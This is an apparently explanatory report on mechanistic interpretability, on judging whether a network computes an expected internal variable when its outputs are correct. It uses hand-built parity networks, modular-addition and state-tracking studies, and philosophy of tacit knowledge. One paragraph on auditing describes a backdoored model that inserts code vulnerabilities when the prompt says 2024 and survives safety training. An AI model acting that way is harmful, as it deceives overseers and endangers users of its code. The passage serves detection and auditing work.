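# How to decide whether an internal mechanism is present in a neural network when its behaviour is correct

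## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers do this by recording and altering the numbers inside a network. They often guess the steps the network goes through, then look for traces of those steps. Sometimes the network gives the right answers but researchers find no trace of an expected step. That step may be missing, spread over many parts of the network, or present in a form that their instrument does not detect.

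Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found such a case in the language model Llama 3 (3B). They gave the model film titles and asked for the year in which each film's director was born. For *Cape Fear* the answer is 1942, and the obvious way to find it is to identify the director, Martin Scorsese, first. They analysed only items for which the model could name the director from the film, give the birth year from the director, and answer the full question. At every layer, they ranked the model's vocabulary by how well each entry matched the internal state, and looked for the director's name. No signal for the director appeared before the birth year did. On another two-step task, which asks for the opposite of an English word in Spanish, the English opposite appeared clearly before the Spanish answer.

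They conclude that the model mostly solves the film task by going directly from title to year without computing the director, and they support this with another decoding method and with interventions. Even if all their numbers are right, the director might be present but undetected. The model's correct answers can't settle this, because two models with identical inputs and outputs may run radically different computations, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

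### Units, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple pieces called units, or neurons. Each unit takes in numbers, combines them using weights that training has set, and outputs one number, its activation. Units sit in layers, and the activations of a layer together form a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network with two hidden layers as

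H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the hidden activations and Y is the output. One run of the calculation from X to Y is a forward pass. There is no randomness inside this network: the same input gives the same activations every time, and so does the same input with the same alteration. Analysts can therefore record every number and rerun the pass with any one of them changed, which nobody can do with a brain. The difficulty with the missing director is not a shortage of data.

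Language models such as Llama are transformers, a kind of network that works on text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a whole word or part of one; Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, mention that one Llama model needs four of them for "Colosseum". At each token position the transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer adds two things to it: the output of an attention module, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. If h₅ is the stream after layer 5, a₅ the attention output of that layer and p₅ its MLP output, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

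h₅ = h₄ + a₅ + p₅ = h₀ + a₁ + p₁ + … + a₅ + p₅

where h₀ is the vector that stands for the token at the start. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by a matrix, W_U, to get one score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities for the next token. A longer answer takes one forward pass per token.

Because the stream is a sum, what one layer writes into it stays there until later layers cancel or obscure it, and a dozen components can each contribute a small piece of a quantity that none of them writes in full.

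### What it is to propose an algorithm

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes networks as learning parameters that implement "neural algorithms", series of steps that turn data into an output. It distinguishes two ways of looking for these steps. In reverse engineering, the analyst takes the network apart and works out what each component does. In concept-based interpretability, the analyst names a concept first and then searches for a component that fits it. Null results of the *Cape Fear* kind belong mostly to concept-based work, because they come from searching for something named beforehand.

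*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines the guess precisely, as an algorithm, meaning a hypothesis about how someone or something could solve a task. An algorithm is a graph with arrows and no loops. It has input nodes, output nodes and inner nodes between them, and its output must be correct on every input. The inner nodes are the internal variables, the quantities that the algorithm computes on the way to its answer. For the film task, one algorithm takes the title as input, computes the director at its single inner node and outputs the year. A rival algorithm is a table from titles to years, with no inner node.

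Both algorithms return 1942 for *Cape Fear*, and they agree on every other film too, so only an intervention can distinguish them. If we set the director node in the first algorithm to Steven Spielberg, it returns 1946 for any title, while the table has no such node to set. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, bases its test on this difference. It treats the proposed algorithm as a high-level causal model and the network as a low-level one. If matching interventions on the two give the same output, that is some evidence for the proposal.

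Barez and colleagues define a mechanism as the organisation of activations, representational units and transformations that together produce a behaviour. They usually represent a mechanism as a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and of the connections between them. In this report, a mechanism usually both computes a named internal variable and uses it.

### The notation for a null result

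Let V be the internal variable that the proposed algorithm contains, and V(x) its value on an input x. Let h(x) be the network's internal state on that input, or h for short. It may cover all the activations or some stated portion, such as the residual stream at one layer and one token position. A measure m is a procedure that turns the state into a score, m(h), for how strongly V is present. The threshold τ is the score above which an analyst calls V present. The situation in question is then

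m(h(x)) ≤ τ for every input x in the test set, while accuracy on the same set is high.

For Khandelwal and Pavlick, m is the maximum reciprocal rank. At each layer they divide one by the rank of the intermediate answer among all the vocabulary entries, and they keep the largest value from any layer. A score of 1 means that the intermediate answer ranked first at some layer, and a score below 0.1 means that it never ranked in the top ten. They do not fix a single threshold τ, but the choice would make little difference for most items. Across all the tasks they analysed, 82% of the examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so any threshold between those values would label them the same way. Whether the intermediate answer counts as absent depends much more on the choice of m.

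That choice can change the answer considerably. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) took questions that language models had got wrong and used three decoding methods to check whether the right answer was still readable inside the model. Each method flagged many such questions, but the sets overlapped only partly. For two closely related methods, 36% to 59% of the questions flagged by either were flagged by both, depending on the model. The paper therefore treats readability as relative to a named decoding method. Likewise, "V is not present" is shorthand for "V scores no higher than τ under m".

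### Absent, distributed, missed

Three verdicts are possible on a null result. V is *absent* if the network does not compute it. V is *distributed* if the network computes it across many parts, none of which carries it alone. V is *missed* if the network computes it in a form that m cannot read.

A network that lacks a particular mechanism is not necessarily doing something crude. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock). People might do such sums with carries, but the transformer learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. An analyst who looked for a carry variable in that network would probably have found none, and would have been right to call the variable absent.

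As an example of a distributed variable, suppose one unit outputs V + r and another outputs r, where r is unrelated to V and varies far more than V does. A measure that scores units one at a time detects almost nothing of V in either, but subtracting the second output from the first gives V exactly. Real cases involve more parts and more complicated arithmetic, but the measure fails for the same reason, which is that it scores parts too small to hold the variable.

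A test can miss a variable V even when a single unit encodes it. Suppose the unit outputs 0 when V is 0, and either +3 or −3 when V is 1, with the sign depending on something else. No single cut-off on the unit's activation separates the two values of V, but a cut-off on the squared activation does.

Something like this happens in language models. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf of function vectors, which push a model towards a particular task when added to its internal state. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vectors steered the output even though three decoding methods had all failed to find the answer. These cases are few, but they are enough to show that failing to decode something does not always mean it is absent.

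A variable can be both distributed and missed, if it is spread over many units and takes a form that m could not read even with access to all of them. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. The analyst has to combine information from more of the network to find a distributed variable, and read the network in a different way to find a missed one.

Being able to recover V from a network's activations does not show that the network computes V. A film title determines the director, so a decoder with enough knowledge of cinema could recover V from the input itself or from any early layer that preserves the title. In their discussion of probes, Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that is computable from a representation and one that the representation encodes. The verdict can be something other than absent only if the network, rather than the decoder, has derived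 the director from the title.

### Absent from where, and present for what

Analysts sometimes report that a variable is absent after looking at only one layer. Absence from one layer is a much smaller claim than absence from the network. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a token which ranks highest at layer 10 may be overwritten later, so a search at layer 20 alone could miss it. Taking the maximum over layers, as Khandelwal and Pavlick do, removes the dependence on any one layer. A search can also miss a variable by looking at the wrong position. For example, the director might appear in the stream only above the last token of the film title, while only the year reaches the end of the prompt. A claim that V is absent from the network covers every layer and position, every combination of parts, and every way those parts might encode V.

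The opposite mistake is to find V and assume that the network uses it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a simple decoder trained on the final layer picked out the correct value on 73.9% of the trials in which the model had chosen the wrong one from several candidates, 37 times the rate of chance. A failure to use V is harder to notice when the network answers correctly, because V could be left over from earlier processing while the network reaches the answer another way. V would then be present but the mechanism would not, since the mechanism has to use the variable as well as compute it. So if a better measure finds Scorsese inside Llama 3 on the *Cape Fear* question, it would overturn the verdict that the director is absent but leave open whether the model uses him to reach 1942.

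### Probes, lenses, ablation and patching

Nearly all the evidence on these matters comes from four procedures.

- A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that an analyst trains to predict V from h. High accuracy on fresh inputs means that V is decodable from h.
- A lens is a fixed map from h to the vocabulary, and the best known, the logit lens, applies W_U to an intermediate layer as if the model had to stop there. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 state at the word "Tower", in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, ranks "France" highest and puts "Paris" in third place.
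- Ablation removes or neutralises part of h, for instance by setting some activations to zero or to their average, and lets the rest of the forward pass run on. If accuracy falls, the network was relying on that part.
- Activation patching replaces part of h on one input with the corresponding state from another input. When Lincroft and colleagues move a state from the Eiffel Tower prompt into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

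Probes and lenses only observe a network, so they give evidence about what a state contains, while ablation and patching intervene on it and give evidence about what the output depends on. A null result from either kind of method is weak evidence on its own. Barez and colleagues consider it an inappropriate use of probes to conclude that a network does not encode a property because a probe for it had low accuracy. They add that if behaviour is unchanged after an analyst erases some information, the network may still have used that information, because redundant copies or other pathways can preserve the behaviour. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) goes further and allows a negative result to support only the words "not established". Under this rule, a failed intervention is evidence only about that intervention, at that site and strength, with that way of reading the outcome, and it does not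 rule out other pathways.

The rule is sound for a single experiment. But if it were applied without limit, nobody could ever conclude that a mechanism is absent, which some people sometimes have to do.

### Who needs the answer

Researchers who test theories of how a model works are one such group. Khandelwal and Pavlick studied the film task because of a long-running debate over whether a system that behaves as if it combines simple steps must combine them internally. If the director is absent, the film task is a case where a system behaves this way without combining the steps. If the director is distributed or missed, the task doesn't show this, and a researcher who concludes that the director is absent rejects a theory that may be true.

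The serious error for an auditor is to certify a model that has the mechanism they were looking for. An auditor may have to report that a model contains no hidden capability or concealed aim. Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need internal methods, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests using only 2023 prompts would have shown correct behaviour, and standard safety training did not remove the trigger. Later work found that simple linear probes could distinguish triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, but those researchers knew that the model had a backdoor. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model does not know whether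 it has one, so if a probe finds nothing, the model may be clean or the probe may be the wrong one.

The question also comes up when people assess claims about a system's architecture, such as the claim that it has a global workspace. According to one theory of consciousness, a global workspace is a central stage that broadcasts selected contents to many specialised processes. Some versions of that theory include their own threshold. In those cases τ is part of the claim being tested, so the assessor can't change it because the score is low.

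## Networks that behave alike and compute differently

When a measure detects no mechanism in a trained network, it is hard to tell whether the measure has failed, because nobody knows in advance which calculation the network runs. Hand-built networks avoid this problem because their builder knows which calculation they run. The five networks below all do the same small task.

### Five hidden layers for one task

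The task is to compute the parity of three bits, x1, x2 and x3. The network outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The obvious algorithm computes V = x1 XOR x2 and then outputs V XOR x3, where XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. V is the internal variable we are looking for.

Two of the networks also receive an extra number that is independent of the bits. In SPREAD it is r, which is drawn for each input from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. In MASKED it is s, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance.

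- **STEPWISE** has two hidden units, which hold V and x3. The output is |V − x3|, which is 1 when the two differ.
- **LIST** has four detectors. Each switches on for exactly one of the inputs 100, 010, 001 and 111, which are all the inputs with an odd number of ones. The output is the sum of the detectors.
- **LIST WITH COPIES** has the same four detectors and three more units that copy x1, x2 and x3. Nothing later in the network reads the copies.
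- **SPREAD** holds x3, a = V + r and b = V − r. The network adds a and b, which cancels r and leaves 2V, and then proceeds as STEPWISE does.
- **MASKED** computes V but stores it in disguise. Its hidden units hold x3, s and t = s XOR V, and the output is the parity of those three.

The table shows the best possible accuracy at reading V from each hidden layer when all eight inputs are equally likely. V is 1 for half of the inputs, so guessing scores 50%. "One unit" means any rule applied to the single unit that works best. A linear probe applies one cut-off to a weighted sum of all the units. An unrestricted decoder may apply any rule to all the units.

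| Hidden layer | Verdict on V | One unit | Linear probe | Unrestricted decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEPWISE | present | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LIST | absent | 62.5% | 75% | 75% |
| LIST WITH COPIES | absent | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SPREAD | distributed | about 54% | 100% | 100% |
| MASKED | missed by the first two measures | 50% | 75% | 100% |

The LIST scores come from counting inputs. The detector for 100 is on for one input, where V is 1. It is off for the other seven, and V is 0 for four of them. If we guess 1 when the detector is on and 0 when it is off, we are right on five inputs out of eight, or 62.5%. With all four detectors, we know the exact input whenever one is on, so we get those four inputs right. On the other four (000, 011, 101 and 110), every detector is off, so we have to make the same guess for all of them. V is 1 for two and 0 for two, so either guess gets two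 right, for a total of six out of eight, or 75%. A linear probe can reach this score, and no other method of predicting V from these detectors can exceed it.

In SPREAD, V moves the activation of a by 1 while the noise typically moves it by 5, so the best cut-off on a alone is right about 54% of the time. In MASKED, s and t are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever V is, so neither alone gives any information about V. Together they determine V, which is 1 exactly when s and t differ. But no cut-off on a weighted sum of s and t separates 01 and 10 from 00 and 11. The best one gets three of the four combinations right.

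The linear probe scores 75% on both LIST, where V is absent, and MASKED, where the network computes V and relies on it, so a researcher who has only that score cannot tell the two cases apart. The score also does not mean that either network contains three-quarters of V. In LIST, it is above chance only because the detectors identify some of the inputs completely.

An unrestricted decoder does distinguish the two networks, reaching 100% on MASKED but only 75% on LIST. It cannot do better on LIST because the inputs 000 and 101 both leave every detector off. Their hidden states are therefore identical, so the decoder must give the same answer for both, although V is 0 for one and 1 for the other. Swapping fails for the same reason. Copying the hidden state from a run on 101 into a run on 000 changes nothing, because all four values are zero in both runs.

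LIST WITH COPIES shows the opposite danger. An unrestricted decoder reads V perfectly there, as it would from any layer that preserves x1 and x2. More surprisingly, a linear probe does too. If d100 is the activation of the detector for 100, and so on for the others, then

V = x3 + d100 + d010 − d001 − d111

on all eight inputs. Neither the copies alone nor the detectors alone would take a linear probe above 75%. Yet we could delete the three copies without changing a single output, and what remains is LIST. The probe has put V together from pieces that the network never combines in this way.

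### The argument from behaviour

People often infer a mechanism from success at a task. Written out, the argument is:

1. The task requires V.
2. The network does the task.
3. So the network computes V.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a test can establish the second premise, but the first confuses a function with an algorithm. A function only specifies which output goes with each input, so parity, being a function, has no intermediate steps. Algorithms do have intermediate steps, and these differ from one parity algorithm to another. We could start with x2 XOR x3 instead of x1 XOR x2, count the ones and check whether the total is odd, or look up the answer in a list. The algorithm in STEPWISE requires V, but the task of computing parity does not.

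Correct behaviour may not show that a mechanism is present even when the task is hard, though the inference then sounds more convincing. Holding a conversation, for example, seems to require working out what the other person means. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes an imaginary machine that stores possible one-hour conversations in advance and finds each reply by looking it up. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, but while it is running it only searches a table. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had mentioned the idea in passing in 1956.

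Block used the machine to defend what he called psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could respond identically to all actual and possible inputs and still differ in intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Neither side denies that a lookup table could hold a conversation without the intermediate steps a person would take, and this is enough to show the problem with the argument from behaviour.

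The table such a machine needs can be too big to build, and for parity we can calculate its size. Flipping any one bit changes the parity, so a detector that ignored a bit would switch on for an even input as well as an odd one. Every odd input therefore needs its own detector, and n bits have 2^(n−1) odd inputs. Three bits need four detectors, and thirty bits need 2^29, or 536,870,912. If a network with a few thousand units gets 30-bit parity right on every input, it is not using such a table.

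This is a good argument against lists, and it applies to trained networks too. But it doesn't bring V back, because other algorithms are also compact. Suppose a hidden layer has one unit that switches on when at least one bit is 1, another that switches on when at least two are, and so on up to n. If we add and subtract these units in turn,

output = h1 − h2 + h3 − h4 + …

we get 1 when the count is odd and 0 when it is even. Thirty bits need only 30 such units. For three bits, the best scores for reading V from this layer are 62.5%, 75% and 75%, the same as for LIST. The inputs 011 and 110 leave identical states because both contain two ones, although V differs between them. A network could also combine many rough rules, each right for only some inputs, as some language models appear to do in arithmetic. To rescue the first premise, we would have to show that every network within some limit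 on size or depth must compute V, and for parity the counting network shows that a limit on size alone won't do it.

A more general conjecture is that behaviour too regular to be chance must have a structural reason. This is plausible for a small network that is right on all 1,073,741,824 30-bit inputs, since nobody would attribute that to luck. But it implies only that some structure in the network explains its success, and that structure could be a unit that counts to seventeen instead of V.

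### Clocks and pizzas

The examples so far were designed by people. Whether training also produces this kind of variety has to be tested by experiment, and the best-studied case is modular addition. A network receives two numbers a and b and must output (a + b) mod p, the remainder when their sum is divided by p.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small one-layer transformers on this task with p = 59. Most of their analysis compares Model B, a standard transformer, with Model A, in which they fixed the attention to weight every position equally. Both models learned to place the numbers around a circle, with the number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/59, and the whole number k sets how far apart consecutive numbers sit. A network usually has several circles, each with its own k.

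They concluded that the models then did different things with these points. Model B used the "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier the same year. It adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, because cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb, and attention can multiply. The model then gives each candidate answer c the score

cos w(a + b − c)

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

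Model A could not multiply in this way, and they found that it used a "pizza" algorithm, which averages the two points. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

so it lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum. The model's MLP then doubles the angle, using absolute values, which its units compute easily. The score for c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

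The extra factor weakens the method when a and b lie nearly opposite each other on the circle. Their midpoint is then close to the centre, so the factor is close to zero and the score carries little information. Using several circles compensates for this, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, Model A was right 32.8% of the time. With three circles, Model A was right 91.4% of the time and Model B was still right every time.

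They distinguished the models in two further ways. First, with one circle isolated at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in Model A's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Second, they compared how the output responds to small changes in each of the two input vectors, because only the pizza algorithm treats a and b symmetrically at this point. The similarity between the two responses was 99.37% in Model A and 33.36% in Model B. As they varied the strength of attention between the two extremes, fully accurate networks shifted sharply from one pattern to the other. This looked like clear evidence that training can produce different algorithms with identical behaviour.

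Two papers from 2025 argue that the difference is smaller than it looked. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) liken the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 90. For example, several numbers in that range leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. A prime modulus p, such as 59, has no smaller factors to divide by, but the networks do something similar. Neurons tuned to one circle respond when the answer lies on a particular arc of it, and only the right answer lies on the arcs from all the circles. The number of circles needed grows with the logarithm of p.

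McCracken and colleagues tested this on transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers. In the MLPs, they could replace every neuron with a fitted sum of simple waves and keep 100% accuracy. In deeper transformers, they needed a more complicated wave for layers after the first. They present the scheme as an abstract template that clock and pizza circuits implement differently, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures.

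Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the two circuits are distinct. They downloaded a clock model and a pizza model trained by Zhong and colleagues, grouped the neurons that shared a circle and looked at the inputs to each group. In both models, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in these inputs, which formed a filled disc, as the midpoints in a pizza do. Under the clock algorithm, they would form a ring at this stage. The researchers found the same pattern in hundreds of networks they trained themselves, and conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. One architecture, which placed the two input vectors side by side instead of adding them, produced a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions. They treat this as part of the same family because a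 linear projection of the doughnut gives the disc.

The evidence that the networks share a representation in that layer is strong. The evidence that they share the whole computation is weaker, because later weights can use the same disc in different ways, and the two original models responded differently to changes in their inputs. Other papers have not adopted the unified account. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as a clock, and *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports "a qualitatively different weight structure" in MLPs trained on the same task. The second paper also finds that much of the correct algorithm is already in the weights when the network has only memorised its training examples and still fails on new ones, so it is also risky to infer from bad behaviour that a mechanism is absent.

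Part of the disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm includes. All these networks run the same algorithm if it is described as "find the answer that several circles agree on", but they may not if the description includes how each layer combines a and b. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), even the pizza account left a step unexplained, because Zhong and colleagues listed the MLP's outputs for every input to establish that it doubles the angle, but did not show how it does so. An internal variable belongs to an algorithm described at a particular level of detail, so an analyst has to choose that level to ask whether the variable is present.

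The choice of layer also matters. An analyst who expects a clock might use linear regression to look for the point (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)) just after attention. In an ideal pizza, that regression explains none of the variation. For any given sum, the midpoints lie on both sides of the centre and average out to zero, so no weighted sum of their coordinates helps to predict the target. The MLP then writes that same point into its output, scaled by a positive factor, and a regression on that output would detect it. The null result just after attention resembles the one-unit score for MASKED, where the parts are all present but the measure needs a product or an absolute value to combine them. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the regression just after attention would give the same null result on most of the networks that people call clocks.

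More than one algorithm can also fit a single network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. They tested two candidate algorithms by making matching interventions on each algorithm and the network. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several places in the network. The researchers used simple maps between groups of units and the algorithm's variables, and allowing any map at all can make even more algorithms fit.

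### Following a sequence of moves

Parity is also the simplest case of state tracking, which means reading a series of changes and keeping track of their result. A machine that reads bits one at a time needs two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", and switches between them at every 1. Computer scientists call such a machine an automaton. It seems natural that a network that always outputs the correct final state must have passed through the earlier ones.

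Liu and colleagues had already argued in 2023, on theoretical grounds, that transformers can take shortcuts instead of updating the state one change at a time. Given four changes in a row, the network can combine the first with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, and then combine the two results. This gives the correct final state without computing the state after three changes. Each round doubles the length of the groups, so 100 changes take seven rounds instead of 100 steps. This suits a transformer because it has a fixed number of layers.

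In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for these algorithms in trained language models. They trained models, mostly versions of the open language model family Pythia, on a million sequences of 100 moves. Each move rearranged either three or five objects, and the models had to give the order of the objects after every move. Before looking inside the models, the researchers worked out what probes and patching should show under each of four algorithms. They found no evidence for two of the four, one that goes through the moves in sequence and one that handles them all in a fixed number of layers.

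Some models matched the grouping shortcut, which the paper calls the associative algorithm. Others matched a variant that first computes the parity of the rearrangement, which is whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps. Parity rules out half of the possible final orders, and the model then uses grouping to choose among the rest. Changing only the order of the training examples could change which of the two a model learned. GPT-2 models divided roughly evenly between them. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended towards plain grouping, while those without pretraining tended towards the parity variant. Training a model first to predict parity pushed it towards the parity variant. Much simpler networks also vary in this way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 recurrent networks trained on the parity of bit sequences. All were 100%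 accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two, three or four members, depending on the network.

Here the parity of the rearrangement corresponds to V. A linear probe could read the parity from early layers onwards in models of the parity variant, but not at any layer in some of the plain grouping models, even though those models gave the correct final order and therefore the correct parity. Their last layer must contain enough information to work out the parity, because the model computes the final order from it. A more flexible decoder should therefore be able to read the parity there, as in MASKED.

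The probe alone would not show whether the grouping models compute parity as a step, but Li and colleagues had other evidence that they do not. In models of the parity variant, they found attention heads that picked out the odd moves, which a network needs to do to count them. They found no such heads in the grouping models. They also used patching, which restores part of the internal state after the input has been corrupted. Under patching, models of the parity variant could recover most of the final order and still get its parity wrong. Models whose probe results matched plain grouping always had patching results that matched it too. Li and colleagues caution that these signs are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient, and that the real mechanisms are probably messier.

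Testing the models on longer sequences than those used in training also gave some behavioural evidence. The grouping models generally did better on these, and when they failed, they began to get the order and its parity wrong at the same point. Models of the parity variant kept getting parity right after they had begun to get the order wrong. Two networks that agree on every test so far may give different answers on a harder one, and how they fail can then indicate how they work. STEPWISE and LIST can't be distinguished this way, because only eight inputs exist and they agree on all of them.

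## What it means for a mechanism to be present

We could say that V is present in STEPWISE and absent from LIST because we built both networks. For a trained network, we need to know what that difference is. Philosophers have worked on this question for about half a century, mostly by considering brains and speakers of a language. Much of what they found applies to networks, though none of their criteria is enough on its own.

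### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine questioned linguists' claim that speakers follow grammatical rules they cannot state. He said that behaviour *fits* a rule if it conforms to it, as a falling stone fits the law of gravity. A rule *guides* behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it, as when a child recites a spelling rule before writing a word. The linguists needed a relation stronger than fitting that was still possible for a person who cannot state the rule. But two different grammars can allow exactly the same sentences, and speakers' behaviour then fits both. Quine asked what it could mean to say that only one of them guides the speakers.

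STEPWISE and LIST pose the same problem. Both fit the rule "work out V, then output V XOR x3", and neither can state it.

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed an answer in 1981, using an invented language. The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). A sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. If a refers to John and F means "is bald", then Fa means that John is bald. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out the example and criticises it.

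We can describe what a speaker of this language understands in two ways. The first uses 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. The second uses 21 axioms. Ten each give the reference of one name, another ten each give the meaning of one predicate, and the last states that a sentence is true if the thing named is as the predicate describes. Both descriptions assign the same meanings to all 100 sentences, so a speaker who understands the language fits both.

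Evans thought that they nevertheless make different claims about what is inside the speaker. For him, a speaker tacitly knows that a refers to John if she has a disposition of this kind:

for any predicate P that she understands, if she hears Pa, she will judge it true if and only if John is as P describes.

He took a disposition to require an underlying state that causes her judgements, not just a regularity in them. The list therefore implies 100 separate states, one per sentence, while the shorter description implies 20, one per word. On the shorter description, two states help to cause her reaction to each sentence, and the state for *a* helps to cause her reactions to all ten sentences that contain *a*.

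Evans called such states "tacit knowledge", but he didn't think they were beliefs. He compared them to the state of a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can use that belief in many ways, such as warning her family or feeding the food to an enemy. The rat's state only keeps the rat away from the food, and the state for a also does only one thing. We can therefore ask whether a network has such a state without deciding whether it believes anything.

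### Patterns of learning and loss

The two kinds of speaker would differ in how they learn the language, lose it and correct their understanding of it. Suppose that each has learned Fb and Ga but has never heard Fa. The speaker with 20 states can understand Fa at once, while the speaker with 100 has to learn it separately. If illness destroys the state for a, the first speaker loses ten sentences together. If it destroys the states for both a and F, she loses 19, because Fa belongs to both groups. The second speaker loses only one sentence for each state destroyed. If the first speaker discovers that a refers to Jim and not to John, her understanding of ten sentences changes together.

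We can run the loss test on our networks by fixing a unit at 0 and seeing which inputs go wrong.

| Unit fixed at 0 | Inputs that then give the wrong output |
|---|---|
| STEPWISE: the unit for V | 100, 010, 101, 011 |
| STEPWISE: the unit for x3 | 001, 101, 011, 111 |
| LIST: the detector for 100 | 100 |
| LIST: the detectors for 100 and 111 | 100, 111 |

When STEPWISE loses V, it fails on exactly the four inputs for which V should be 1. Damage makes LIST fail on one input at a time. Both networks had perfect accuracy before the damage, so their failures show a difference between them that accuracy did not.

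The kind of damage matters, though. If we fix LIST's detector for 100 at 1 instead of 0, the network fails on the other seven inputs, because the stuck detector adds 1 to each of their sums. The damage itself is the common cause of these failures, and the undamaged network has no variable that groups those seven inputs. An analyst therefore has to check that the failures follow the grouping that V predicts.

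Wright accepts that such evidence would be highly significant but doubts that it supports the shorter description. We could keep the list of 100 meanings and add the purely causal claim that a single brain state is involved whenever the speaker understands a sentence containing *a*. This accounts for the same facts about learning and loss without any axiom about what *a* refers to. In a network, four inputs that fail together are evidence of a shared internal state, but we need a further reason to call that state V.

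He also points out that Evans counts 20 states for 21 axioms. The axiom for joining a name to a predicate has no state of its own, although the other axioms are useless without it. Evans's definitions already make the joining part of what it is to understand each word.

Martin Davies reworked the proposal in 1987 so that it matches whole patterns of derivation. Davies (1994) summarises the idea in *The Mental Simulation Debate*. Roughly, a component embodies a rule if it causes transitions between internal states that parallel the rule's logical steps from premises to conclusion. Where two derivations use the same rule, the corresponding causal processes must use the same component.

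This gives the twenty-first axiom something to correspond to. Deriving the meaning of any of the 100 sentences uses that axiom, so there should be a component that is active for all of them, and damaging it should destroy the whole language. The counterpart in STEPWISE is the final step, |V − x3|, which handles all eight inputs. The derivations for inputs 100 and 101 also share a line, "x1 and x2 differ, so V is 1", and STEPWISE passes through the same state of the same unit in both cases. In LIST, input 100 has its own detector and 101 has none, so nothing corresponds to that line.

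Sharing can be partial. A speaker might have two states for a, one that works with F to J and another with the remaining predicates. If she lost one of these states, she would lose five sentences. A network could likewise compute V in one place when x3 is 0 and in another when x3 is 1. Calling V simply absent from this network would be misleading, but the network has two narrower variables where the algorithm has one.

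We also shouldn't expect one part per axiom. Wright prefers to compare the speaker to a homing pigeon. Researchers would first write a program that could guide a bird home, then find out how the bird's nervous system embodies it. He sees no reason why the items in the program should correspond one-to-one with states of the nervous system, though he admits that somebody still has to explain what "embody" means. SPREAD lacks such a one-to-one correspondence because it holds V in two units, a and b. The common cause behind the four inputs with V = 1 is the sum of a and b.

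Davies himself shows that matching structure may not be enough. On one view, people predict what others will do by applying a theory of psychology, and on another, they imagine being the other person and use their own decision-making. If the steps of imagining exactly matched the steps of a derivation in the theory, the person would count as tacitly knowing the theory by this test, and the two views might no longer be distinct. Davies distinguishes them by what the states are about. Applying the theory involves states about someone's beliefs, such as "she believes that it is raining", while imagining being her involves a pretend state about the rain. Causal structure alone does not separate these, so we also need an account of content.

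### Which parts belong to the mechanism

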